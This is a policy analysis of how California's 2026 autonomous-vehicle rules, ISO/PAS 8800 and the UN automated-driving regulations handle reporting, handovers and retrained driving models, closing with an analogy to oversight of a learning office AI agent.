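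Companies also drove in different places. A car on a quiet suburban road meets fewer difficult situations per mile than one in the centre of San Francisco. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could calculate a separate rate for city streets. A company that deliberately tested difficult junctions would look worse than one that avoided them.

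The annual totals also combined different software versions. A company that released a new model every six weeks would have used about nine versions in a year. If the last version needed twice as many interventions as each of the others, the annual rate would rise by about a ninth, which a change of routes could easily hide.

The rule did not cover driver assistance, because California regulates a car as autonomous only if its system is at Level 3 or above. A Level 2 system may steer through an entire city trip, but its maker did not have to report disengagements, however often the owner took over. The rule also applied only to testing, so a company's most mature cars no longer appeared in the data once they entered commercial service.

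The California DMV's new *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* makes it harder for a company to avoid the reports by calling a prototype driver assistance. A car now counts as autonomous if the maker designed it "with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above, even if a person monitors it during testing. The department can use demonstrations and media reports as evidence. The rules still don't cover genuine Level 2 systems.

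### The department's reason for ending the reports

The state approved the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A year earlier, the department's draft still had a section on disengagements. Companies objected that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially when a test driver is on board, and that other measures are more closely related to safety.

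The California DMV accepted this argument. It wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights" and that the old rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

The old definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, so it did not include routine deactivations. Companies may have reported more than they had to, or the department may have interpreted the rule broadly. Either way, the department could have kept the old definition and told companies to leave out routine deactivations.

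The new count includes only takeovers in response to a failure. It therefore excludes the routine events that the old text never covered, but also takeovers that safety required when nothing had failed. The department could have asked for failure-related and safety-required takeovers in separate columns, which would have answered the industry's objection without losing the safety-required ones.

### The new monthly report

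Section 227.56 of the new testing rules applies when a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This term, from SAE International's vocabulary, means a malfunction in the automated driving system (ADS) or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis.

Companies must report these takeovers every month, around the middle of the following month, even if there were none. Each entry contains:

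- the date and time;
- the location, to four decimal places of latitude and longitude;
- the underlying cause, chosen from categories such as a software issue, a hardware issue, the actions of other road users, weather, construction or loss of communication, with an explanation in plain language.

The exact time and place improve on the old reports, which gave only the type of road. A separate monthly report gives each car's automated mileage. With a new model every six weeks, a month contains one or two versions instead of the roughly nine in a year, so a sudden change in the failure rate is easier to notice.

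The entry omits the software version and the car's identification number. It also no longer shows who initiated the takeover, so a reader cannot tell whether the system prompted the driver or the driver noticed the problem unprompted. That field was one of the most useful in the old report for judging human oversight.

The California DMV learns a test car's version number only from the permit application or an incident investigation. A company that releases a new version every six weeks would release 17 more during a two-year permit, and the rules do not list new versions among the changes the company must report. Adding the version number to the monthly report would take companies almost no work and would let the department compare each version with the previous one.

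One provision requires companies to report every takeover in response to a failure, even if a simulation predicts that the car would not have crashed.

### Whether a misjudgement counts as a malfunction

Suppose a company tests version 13 of the motorway car's software in California. The car approaches a dark lorry that has broken down under a bridge, and the network does not recognise it. The test driver brakes hard and stops in time. The cameras and computer worked as designed, so under the ISO standards the cause was an insufficiency, not a malfunction. The old rule would have required the company to report the takeover because it was necessary for safety, but it is unclear whether the new rule would.

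A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the network ran correctly and produced a wrong answer, as every network sometimes does. It could add that the system drove well before and after the lorry, so nothing prevented it from driving "on a sustained basis".

There is also a good case for reporting the event. The definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and failing to brake for a lorry is degraded driving. The list of causes includes the weather and the actions of other road users, so the cause does not have to be a computer fault. The California DMV also writes that it wants data on "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions".

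The broader interpretation fits the purpose of the rule better. Under the narrow one, the count could omit most of the events that involve learned software. Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64% of the early disengagements mainly to machine learning, and many of those may have been misjudgements by systems that were working normally. In Tempe, the system mispredicted the pedestrian's path and, as designed, withheld braking. A timely takeover would have prevented the crash, but a company using the narrow interpretation would not have reported that takeover.

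A takeover at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) probably does not count either, because the rules treat leaving the ODD and a system failure as separate reasons for a fallback. A sentence in the reporting template's data dictionary could settle what companies must do about misjudgements.

### Two companies with ten failures each

Suppose Companies A and B each test their cars for 100,000 miles. In each fleet, the test drivers take control ten times after a system failure. Company B also tells its drivers to step in whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 40 more times. Engineers review the recordings and conclude that 15 of those 40 takeovers were necessary for safety.

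| What the company reports | Company A | Company B | Miles per report, A | Miles per report, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every takeover, as the department described the old rule | 10 | 50 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures and takeovers that safety required, as in the old text | 10 | 25 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures only, as in the new rule | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If both companies report every takeover, Company B looks five times worse, although its cars failed just as often. It could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. The new rule largely removes that incentive, which is the best argument for it.

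But the new rule also hides a possible difference between the cars. In 15 cases, Company B's car was heading for trouble and a person prevented it. Company A's cars may have handled such situations well, or they may have handled them just as badly without its drivers noticing, as happened with many drivers in the test-track experiments. Either way, the count is ten failures for each company.

The new count also gives companies a new way to improve their figures, because it depends on whether a company thinks something malfunctioned rather than whether it thinks a takeover was necessary. If Company A decides that six of its ten failures were misjudgements by a working model, it reports four and appears to drive 25,000 miles between failures.

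Neither total shows the effect of an update. Suppose Company A drove 80,000 of its miles with version 12 and had two failures, then drove 20,000 with version 13 and had eight. Its failure rate rose from one per 40,000 miles to one per 2,500. The monthly reports would show the increase, but an outsider would not know that the new version had caused it.

### Stops in the road and hard braking

A driverless car has no test driver to take over, so the California DMV requires different reports for it. Companies must report every immobilisation, a stop in an active lane that requires someone to retrieve or drive the car. The report gives the speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there, what the company tried first, and how the car finally moved. The company must also state whether any of its other cars were stuck within 50 metres. This is useful for fleet learning, because cars running the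 same model are likely to fail in the same situation.

This count leaves out most help from remote assistants. If a car stops at roadworks and an assistant sends it a new path, the car continues by itself, so the stop does not appear to meet the definition. A car could therefore need help every few miles and have no immobilisations to report.

Companies must also report hard braking by test cars, with or without a driver. An event counts if the system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The report includes the car's identification number, how the system classified the object it braked for, the distance to that object and how fast the car was approaching it.

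These figures could reveal errors in the motorway car that the takeover reports would miss. If version 12 brakes sharply for a bridge's shadow, the entry might read "no recognized object". But if the network misclassified the shadow as a vehicle, the entry would list a vehicle, and the department would need to request the camera footage to find the error.

Late braking would also show up. Suppose version 13 starts to brake for a stationary lorry only 80 metres away, while travelling at 110 kilometres per hour (30.6 metres per second). Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 5.8 metres per second squared, well above the comfortable 4. The department could tell from the distance and speed alone that the car had reacted late. But if the car did not brake at all, there would be no event to report.

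Companies persuaded the California DMV to relax this reporting duty, arguing that the draft would cover harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public about safety. The DMV changed the threshold, removed a requirement to explain the cause and remedy of each event, and limited the reports to faster roads, where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. The reports therefore leave out city streets with a limit of 25 or 30 mph, where cars meet many pedestrians and cyclists.

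### What companies report after deployment

Separate rules apply once a company has permission to operate its cars outside a testing programme, which California calls deployment. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires quarterly reports on mileage for all automated cars, takeovers after a system failure for Level 3 cars, and immobilisations for Level 4 and 5 cars. These reports fill a large gap in the old system, which had no disengagement reports from cars in ordinary use.

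Companies have to report less after deployment than during testing. They do not have to report hard braking regularly, although they must include a year of braking events in their first application. To protect owners' privacy, the maker of a privately owned car does not have to give the date, location or identification number when it reports a takeover.

That makes the missing software version a bigger problem for the motorway car than for a test fleet. With a six-week cycle, a quarter contains three or four versions, so without dates nobody outside the company could work out which version was running during a takeover. A version number would solve this without revealing anything about the owner, since thousands of cars share it.

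The reports would also omit many of the events that matter. Pressing the accelerator to cancel unnecessary braking may not count as taking over the driving. If version 13 fails to detect the lorry while the driver is reading, the driver may never step in. The crash would then appear in the collision reports, which California requires in the same form as the federal regulator does.

The duties started at different times. Sierra Daily News reported that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months. The first two rows below assume that the rules took effect on the day of their approval:

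| Duty | Cars | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on failures, immobilisations, hard braking and mileage | Test cars | 26 August 2026, after a delay of 120 days |
| Quarterly reports on failures, immobilisations and mileage | Deployed cars | The quarter from July to September 2026 |
| Emergency line, voice link and response to geofencing messages | Driverless cars of up to 10,000 pounds, in testing or deployment | 1 July 2026 |
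| Notices from police officers about traffic violations | Test cars and deployed cars | 1 July 2026 |

The police notices provide evidence that does not come from the company. An officer who sees an automated car break a traffic law can record the violation, time and place, and the company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the case as urgent. The notices cannot give a reliable rate of violations because they depend on an officer being there. They can reveal errors that no driver or remote assistant corrected.

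Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules do not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### How police and firefighters can take control

California gives police and firefighters a direct override only if the maker has built one into the car. In that case, the override must let them immobilise or move the car as an emergency requires, and the company must train them to use it. Otherwise they have to work through the company's staff.

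The California DMV's draft would have gone further than the final rule. Companies that build cars without a steering wheel or pedals said they could not comply, and others argued that only the federal regulator may prescribe vehicle equipment. Some warned that published instructions for overriding a car could help people misuse it. The DMV says the final rule follows a 2024 state law, which requires access to an override only if the car has one.

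Every company that operates driverless cars must also publish a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to approach the car, tell whether it is in automated mode, switch that mode off, and confirm that it is off. Crews need to confirm this because a stopped car could start moving again. Companies must review the plan at least once a year, instead of every quarter as the draft proposed.

Geofencing lets emergency officials order many cars at once to leave or avoid an area. The company must send the order within two minutes, and it stays in force for as long as the official specifies. When an agency wants to start sending geofencing messages, the company has 30 business days to give it the necessary information.

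Retraining a model can change whether a car pulls over for a siren, but it doesn't change what a switch that cuts power to the motors does. The draft contained detailed requirements on recognising emergency vehicles. The department replaced them with a certificate that the system is designed to detect active emergency vehicles and respond as traffic law requires. A company certifies this when it applies for a permit or a modification, not when it releases a new version.

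### Comments from companies and the public

The department received 80 written comments on the draft and heard 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco in June 2025. Participants included Waymo, Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, the Teamsters union, and San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments.

The industry won many changes besides the end of disengagement reports. For example, the draft gave companies 72 hours to answer a preliminary enquiry and ten days to answer a formal request for information. The final rules instead require a good-faith response within a reasonable time, although the department can set a shorter limit if it suspects an imminent hazard. The department also dropped individual permits for remote assistants, because they advise the car rather than drive it.

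Some people wanted the state to intervene less. James Kaen, a member of the public, proposed a single permit with milestones and lower mileage requirements for companies with a good safety record, to bring cheaper transport sooner. The California DMV replied that a one-time permit would make it harder to adapt a company's operating limits to new conditions and "technology updates".

About 20 members of the public opposed the rules in general terms. Two others proposed a "strike system". In one version, a company with more than three accidents would have to attend a public hearing and could lose its right to operate. The department rejected this because a fixed number of events would be too rigid. A limit of three would be a poor measure, since a large fleet would reach it sooner than a small one with a much worse crash rate. But unlike the final rules, the proposal would have let everyone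 know in advance when the state had to act.

### Updates that California requires but does not review

California expects deployed cars to change. The California DMV requires a company applying for a deployment permit to certify that it will update the driving system as needed to improve safety, and in time for any change in traffic law. The company must also have a process for keeping its maps current.

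Once the maker has validated and released a safety update, it must not let a privately owned car's automated system drive on public roads until the car has installed the update. If version 13 of the motorway car is such an update, an owner who prefers version 12 has to drive manually. This gets fixes into cars quickly, but it forces drivers to give up a version whose weaknesses they have learned. The maker has to tell owners that the update is available and how to get it, but does not have to explain how the car's behaviour has changed.

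The maker itself decides whether it has validated the new version. Section 228.12(b) lists seven changes for which a company needs an amended permit before it can deploy them:

1. a different SAE level;
2. a new type of road;
3. an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph;
4. a new geographic area;
5. the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather;
6. a new make or model of vehicle;
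7. different days or hours of operation.

A robotaxi company that wants to run its cars an hour later at night needs approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, an updated description of its safety case and at least 25,000 miles of testing. It needs none of these to retrain or replace the network that detects pedestrians, as long as the cars keep to the same roads, hours and speeds.

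The draft had an eighth item, apparently covering changes to how emergency crews interact with the car. The California DMV removed it because it could delay quick software updates, such as one that helps crews switch off the system faster. That concern is reasonable, but an update that makes the system harder to switch off would not need an amended permit either.

The department also dropped a rule that would have covered retraining more directly. Under the draft, a company would have had to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core safety information. Companies objected that the meaning of "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. The department could have defined the term to include, for example, a switch to a new driving model that performs worse in any known scenario or gives people less time to take over.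 Instead, it will see the safety case when a company applies for a permit or permit change, or when the department asks for it.

For test cars, this means at least every two years, because the permit has to be renewed. But a deployment permit remains valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A company that never changes any of the seven items could therefore replace its driving model many times without having to send the department a new safety case.

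The department can still act when something goes wrong. A company must send the department a copy of any federal defect report on the day it files the report. The department can immediately suspend cars with an open recall of their driving system, and it can restrict deployed fleets as well as test fleets. These powers depend on someone noticing a problem after the new model is on the road.

California comes closest to regulating machine learning in its safety case requirement. A company's safety case must describe its evidence on functional safety, the safety of the intended function, cybersecurity, operational safety and "artificial intelligence safety", and the department may ask outside experts to review it. The rules do not define AI safety or name a standard for it. The department explains only that the term covers risks unique to machine learning, and that companies must state which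 standards and practices they have followed.

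## 2024 to 2026: ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN rules address AI and driverless cars

A company could cite ISO/PAS 8800 to meet California's requirement for evidence on AI safety. ISO published this publicly available specification in December 2024 and already plans to revise it. The specification covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers how engineers build and maintain a learned component. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for the complete driving system, including how it returns control to a person.

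### How ISO/PAS 8800 extends the older standards

The specification adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system. It extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies, such as a network failing to distinguish a shadow from an obstacle. The specification also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance and does not need to interpret the road.

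One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, the subject Salay and colleagues raised in 2017. Another deals with identifying software units inside a neural network, a practical problem because many ISO 26262 techniques apply to individual units.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for an assurance argument, which resembles the safety case in UL 4600 but covers only the AI. ISO decided against detailed requirements because AI has too many uses in cars and changes too fast. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose the technology, prepare the data, train and test the model, analyse its weaknesses and monitor it in use. They may return to an earlier stage because of what they learn at a later one.

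ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard analysis, so it adds no new way to rate how well a driver can take over. The AI engineers must tell the engineers of the wider system about any safety requirement that the AI doesn't fully meet, or meets only in some conditions. The car's engineers can then compensate, but only for weaknesses that somebody has found. If they learn that version 13 of the motorway car's software doesn't detect dark vehicles until they are 80 metres away, for example, they could lower the car's speed or have it request a takeover earlier.

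Software tools that use AI get no specific guidelines either. A carmaker might use such a tool to label the clips its fleet uploads, and the next driving model would then learn any consistent labelling error.

### From missed stop signs to training images

The British standards body BSI published a worked example, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The component finds traffic signs in camera images. The engineers start with the number of stop signs a car may miss and work down to the training data:

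| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component: missed signs | Detect the sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres |
| Component: false detections | Report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames when there is none |
| Component: position | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Network | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, in varying rain, fog, glare and light, and with damaged or partly hidden signs |
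| Data | Relevant images with accurate labels, balanced between kinds of sign and covering all those conditions |

A frame is a single camera image. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors.

The 95% is an average over frames. If the network failed in a random 5% of frames, the car would still detect almost every sign, because it gets many images of each. But a network could also average 95% while missing one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears, perhaps because a branch covers part of it. Engineers therefore need to count missed signs as well as missed frames.

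If a camera takes 20 images a second and the system wrongly detects a stop sign in 1% of them, it will report a false stop sign every five seconds on average. The braking software therefore has to wait for several detections, and the car travels part of the 80 metres while it waits.

In the example, the engineers have about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign from German roads, but the car is for Britain. They remove the signs that Britain does not use, merge rare ones, such as warnings about particular animals, and discard surplus speed limit signs. They have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. People who had no part in developing the model prepare the data for the final verification and include especially difficult images, such as those of partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

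The completeness requirement is hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Each kind of sign has about 1,200 original images on average. Even if only half the combinations can occur on a real road, that is one or two images per combination, before the engineers set aside a fifth of them for testing. Synthetic images can fill the gaps, but the strength of the evidence for those conditions then depends on how realistic the synthetic images are.

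### Retraining under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins' example ends before release, but ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the period after release. It covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk, preventing misuse and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. One part is titled "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment".

That sequence fits fleet learning, and its explicit re-approval step improves on ISO 21448, which left it unclear whether a retrained model needs a new release decision. Because ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, the manufacturer can approve the retrained model itself.

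No heading in ISO's detailed table of contents covers a network that changes itself inside the car. The sequence also requires training to be finished before validation starts, but a network that keeps adjusting its weights on the road never finishes training. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore appears neither to ban in-vehicle learning nor to provide a procedure for it. A manufacturer that wanted to use in-vehicle learning would have to argue much the same case as under UL 4600.

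The treatment of data may be the most useful contribution for fleet learning, because engineers can at least trace what they added to the training set. Hawkins quotes requirements to link each dataset requirement to a safety requirement and to take account of weaknesses that appear after deployment.

If version 13's training clips show far more needless braking than late braking, engineers analysing the dataset for safety should identify the imbalance and ask which safety requirement it threatens. They might then test thoroughly for late braking, even if nobody had thought of a dark lorry under a bridge.

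Engineers should also be careful with combined scores. A new version could make fewer false detections but miss more real obstacles while its mean average precision stays at 0.90. Hawkins points out that engineers need to understand how each measure contributes to the combined score. After retraining, they would do better to compare missed obstacles, false detections and position errors separately.

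### ISO/TS 5083 for the whole driving system

A network can meet all its own requirements in a car that is still unsafe, for instance because the driver gets too little warning. ISO/TS 5083 covers the complete automated driving system, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO also names ISO/TS 5083 as a standard engineers can use for the hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out.

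That wider analysis should include the user's role. For the motorway car, engineers could use ISO/PAS 8800 to examine how soon version 13 detects a failing camera. Whether five seconds is then enough for someone who has been reading depends on the driver, the speed and what the car does if nobody responds.

Monitoring in operation also has to cover the whole system. If the records show that owners take over more slowly than the maker assumed, the maker has to give them more time or rely on them less, even if the network is performing as specified. Mudunuri and colleagues draw on ISO/TS 5083 for monitoring measures of this kind.

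### One set of technical rules in two legal forms

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that manufacturers had feared national rules would keep a car developed for one market out of others. Experts had also drafted 93 amendments to existing vehicle regulations to go with the rules.

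WP.29 adopted two instruments because its members belong to two different treaties. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says both instruments have the same technical requirements.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| How it takes effect | Directly, in countries that have not opted out | Each country puts all or part of it into national law |
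| Who checks the maker | A type-approval authority | Depends on the country, which may allow self-certification |
| Approval abroad | Other parties recognise it | No mutual recognition |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties that the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The global technical regulation has no such date. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting the regulation, and that a party that cannot adopt it must give WP.29 the reason in writing. NHTSA asked for comments on conflicts with its own safety standards and on the effect on innovation. In July it also began work on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, with comments open for a year.

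At a working party meeting in January, China's representative described a national regulation that is based on the draft global text and adds further provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026)). This is presumably GB 44721-2026, the mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

### How the car hands over control

The UN rules distinguish driving features by whether they need a fallback user, a person who must resume driving when the system prompts them to. The motorway car needs one, unlike a driverless taxi. According to AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that the fallback user is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, it must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for a minimal risk condition.

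The handover rules were under revision before they took effect. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to almost every stage of the handover, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

The proposal would first clarify when a handover begins, which the adopted text does not clearly define for handovers that the system initiates. An early notice, for example that the motorway ends in two minutes, would not count as the start.

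Throughout the handover, the car would have to give a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and strengthen the warning if the user did not re-engage in time. It would also have to stop activities that it had allowed only because it was driving. This would switch off a film on the car's screen but would not affect a book or a phone.

The proposals would also change what counts as a "suitably engaged" user from someone who touches the steering wheel to someone who is in a position to operate the controls, looks at areas relevant to driving and responds appropriately to the handover. The last condition is valuable because the test-track experiments showed that drivers can look at an obstacle and still not respond.

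If the user was still not engaged when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handover, explain why and come to a stop. If the user had asked for the handover, the car could instead continue driving.

The proposal to share control during the handover is harder to judge. The system would gradually reduce its steering and braking as the user took over, but could increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely. This would help a driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the situation. But if the driver of the motorway car looks up and swerves to avoid a dark lorry that version 13 has not detected, the system may treat the swerve as the danger and steer back towards the lorry.

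In a car that needs no fallback user, a passenger may still ask to drive. The five sponsors worry that readers could misinterpret the current text as requiring the system to begin a handover on every such request. They want the system to begin one only if it can establish that the person is available to drive. The system would still have to respond to the request, but it could respond by continuing to drive.

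None of these proposals, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, would require a maker to repeat driver tests after retraining the system. They would make the handover more uniform between versions, which should help drivers used to an older one.

### Stopping safely without a user

According to an April 2026 SAE International paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makers do not have to report when a car achieves the mitigated risk condition by stopping in an unsafe location. The rules do not define an unsafe location, nor do they require makers to report conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre. California, by contrast, requires reports of driverless cars stuck in an active lane.

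The group writing guidance on the rules discussed the gap in July but postponed the question of what to do when the chosen stopping place contributes to a later collision. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a Canadian proposal that would require the system to select a suitable condition before trying to reach it. The proposal would also name a lane, a hard shoulder and a parking space as examples of where the car might stop.

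The role of remote staff is also unsettled. A British paper from October separates remote termination, which disables the driving features until someone lifts the order, from fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. Britain wants to agree on definitions before considering what a car must do when expected remote help does not come.

### Safety management, safety cases and monitoring

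Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

A safety management system is the organisation and set of processes a company uses to control risk. The authority or assessor examines, for example, who is responsible for safety and how staff learn of problems. Examining the system is useful when a product changes often, because the processes can stay in place when the model changes. But a company can easily document processes without doing much. One proposal from July 2026 would delete a sentence in the guidance about actively developing and maintaining staff competence through structured training. The replacement would be a check that training plans exist and are kept up to date, which is simpler to audit but a weaker sign that staff are competent.

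The safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An outside body reviews the safety case, unlike under UL 4600. Under Regulation 185, this is the approval authority, while under the global regulation it may be a designated assessor in some countries.

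The comparison with a careful driver gives the safety case a target that UL 4600 lacks, but the target is hard to measure because no crash rate exists for such drivers. The comparison is easier in individual situations, where engineers can ask, for example, whether a careful driver would have stopped for a lorry under a bridge, and test whether version 13 does.

Britain has also found that some requirements in the text have no matching provision on how to assess them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Two authorities could fill those gaps differently.

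After release, makers have to monitor their cars and report safety problems. The European Commission has been testing which safety performance indicators could help with this, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large study of American drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the indicator would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

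Those are good results for such simple measures, but the data come from human drivers. An automated car may keep a safe distance from the vehicles it detects and still crash into one it fails to detect. The indicators would need separate testing on automated cars, and possibly again after a major change to the driving model.

### Changes after approval and learning inside the car

Regulators have discussed learning in individual cars for at least five years. In early 2021, the UN working party on automated vehicles heard that continuous learning in a single vehicle, rather than a whole fleet, was an issue for regulation (GlobalAutoRegs). In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, proposed banning functions that learn by themselves in operation.

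In 2022, the expert from OICA, the carmakers' international association, agreed with the FIA about online learning and supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval must be approved before deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also records a comment from the UN's telecommunications agency that AI software would need to be frozen and tested first. A frozen network cannot learn in the car, so this position allows only fleet learning.

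In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a more flexible approach, in which makers would have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. The Dutch paper presents this as a way to avoid test procedures for particular AI products and re-approval of model updates. It would suit a six-week cycle well and get safety fixes to drivers sooner. But no authority would examine the new model itself, so everything would depend on the maker's process.

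Regulation 185 does not seem to settle whether systems may keep learning in the vehicle, because the working group has listed "software parameter adaptation" for a second phase of work, along with system updates and their thresholds. The phrase could cover anything from a car that learns its owner's preferred following distance to a network that adjusts its own weights. None of GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the 2026 working papers mentions banning or permitting in-vehicle learning.

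In practice, the bigger obstacle is probably the register of software versions that UN Regulation 156 requires.

Another open question is who would be responsible for a retrained model. Britain and its approval authority are considering whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. The supplier would avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle type, but it might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could be unclear. If the supplier retrained the model, it would know what had changed in the network, while the carmaker would have the evidence on how drivers respond in that car.

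### Objections to the UN approach

The rules deliberately set no fixed tests. According to the law firm Sidley, they do not set a "single, bright-line performance metric" (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick Manufacturing Group, welcomed the rules as neutral about technology and use. He expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that had caused confusion and extra work (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026). A fixed set of track tests would also encourage makers to train their models for those tests.

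Because of this flexibility, much depends on who reads the safety case. Under the 1958 Agreement, approval in one country counts in the others, so a lenient authority could affect roads in other countries. WP.29 is responding with a shared guidance document and regular workshops where authorities compare interpretations. The workshops began in October 2026 and may run until November 2028. The guidance went to WP.29 in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027, so Regulation 185 could be in force for more than a month before the authorities have an agreed interpretation.

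National rules may also diverge again under the global regulation, because countries can choose to adopt only parts of it. Carmakers would then have different duties in different countries, even though the rules used the same terms.

Japan has raised a more technical concern about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It acknowledges that these systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce in new places, but warns that investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find the cause of a crash. This is a problem for rules that rely on makers to learn from incidents. If nobody knows why version 13 failed to detect the lorry, the maker can retrain the model on more lorries but cannot be sure it has corrected the cause.

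Carmakers and their suppliers argued in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023) that existing UN regulations still worked for machine learning as cars then used it, but regulators are now discussing end-to-end systems, in which a single model does all the driving. Japan has asked for no immediate restrictions on these systems and wants the working group to identify the problems, decide whether the systems need requirements of their own, and only then draft amendments.

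The FIA supports the new rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). The group responsible for the second phase will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and must deliver its drafts by January 2029. If Regulation 185 takes effect on schedule, the maker of the motorway car will release about 17 more versions before that deadline.

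## What the car rules leave open for general AI that keeps learning

The UN working group that will draft rules on changes to approved driving systems knows what those systems are for. But a general AI agent can do many kinds of work, and its users often decide day to day which kind it does.

Suppose a company gives such an agent access to its shared files, its accounting program and a bank account. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, corrects spreadsheets and sends payments of up to 5,000 euros. The agent's developer retrains the model every six weeks, partly on records of what customers' staff corrected or stopped.

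The car rules assume that a system works in a bounded domain, is safe when stopped, takes commands from an identified person with working controls, and changes in discrete versions, and that people soon notice any harm it causes. They also assume that learning does not change how the system responds to an override.

### The office agent and the first five assumptions

An operational design domain lists roads, speeds and weather. The company can similarly limit the agent by folder, payee and amount. Conventional software can enforce those limits outside the model, like the safety envelope that Salay and colleagues suggested for cars. But such limits restrict only what the agent does, while much of the risk comes from what it reads. A supplier's email can contain anything from a new account number to a legal threat. The company has no list of the emails that the agent handles badly, so it can't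 exclude them the way a carmaker can exclude snow.

Stopping the agent is also less safe than stopping a car. A car on the hard shoulder is usually out of danger. If the agent stops halfway through reorganising a folder, staff may not be able to find their files, and if it stops after sending a payment, the bank may be unable to recover the money. The company can create a safe state for some tasks, for example by keeping the old version of every file and holding outgoing payments for an hour so that a stop also cancels those in the queue. It has to arrange this for each kind of task before the agent starts.

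The person with the controls is also harder to identify. The employee who assigned the task, the IT department, the developer and the bank can each stop a different part of the agent's work, and perhaps none of them is watching at night. Suppose an accountant has to approve every payment, and the agent prepares 300 a day, of which one in 1,000 is wrong. The accountant sees a wrong payment about every three working days. After approving 1,000 correct ones, the accountant may look at a wrong one and still approve it, much as some test-track drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

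The company can test this more easily than a carmaker can. It can slip wrong payments into the queue, block them from leaving the bank, and count how many the accountant rejects. As with drivers, 29 rejections out of 29 would support a claim that the accountant catches at least 90% of wrong payments. The test endangers nobody, so the company could repeat it for every new model.

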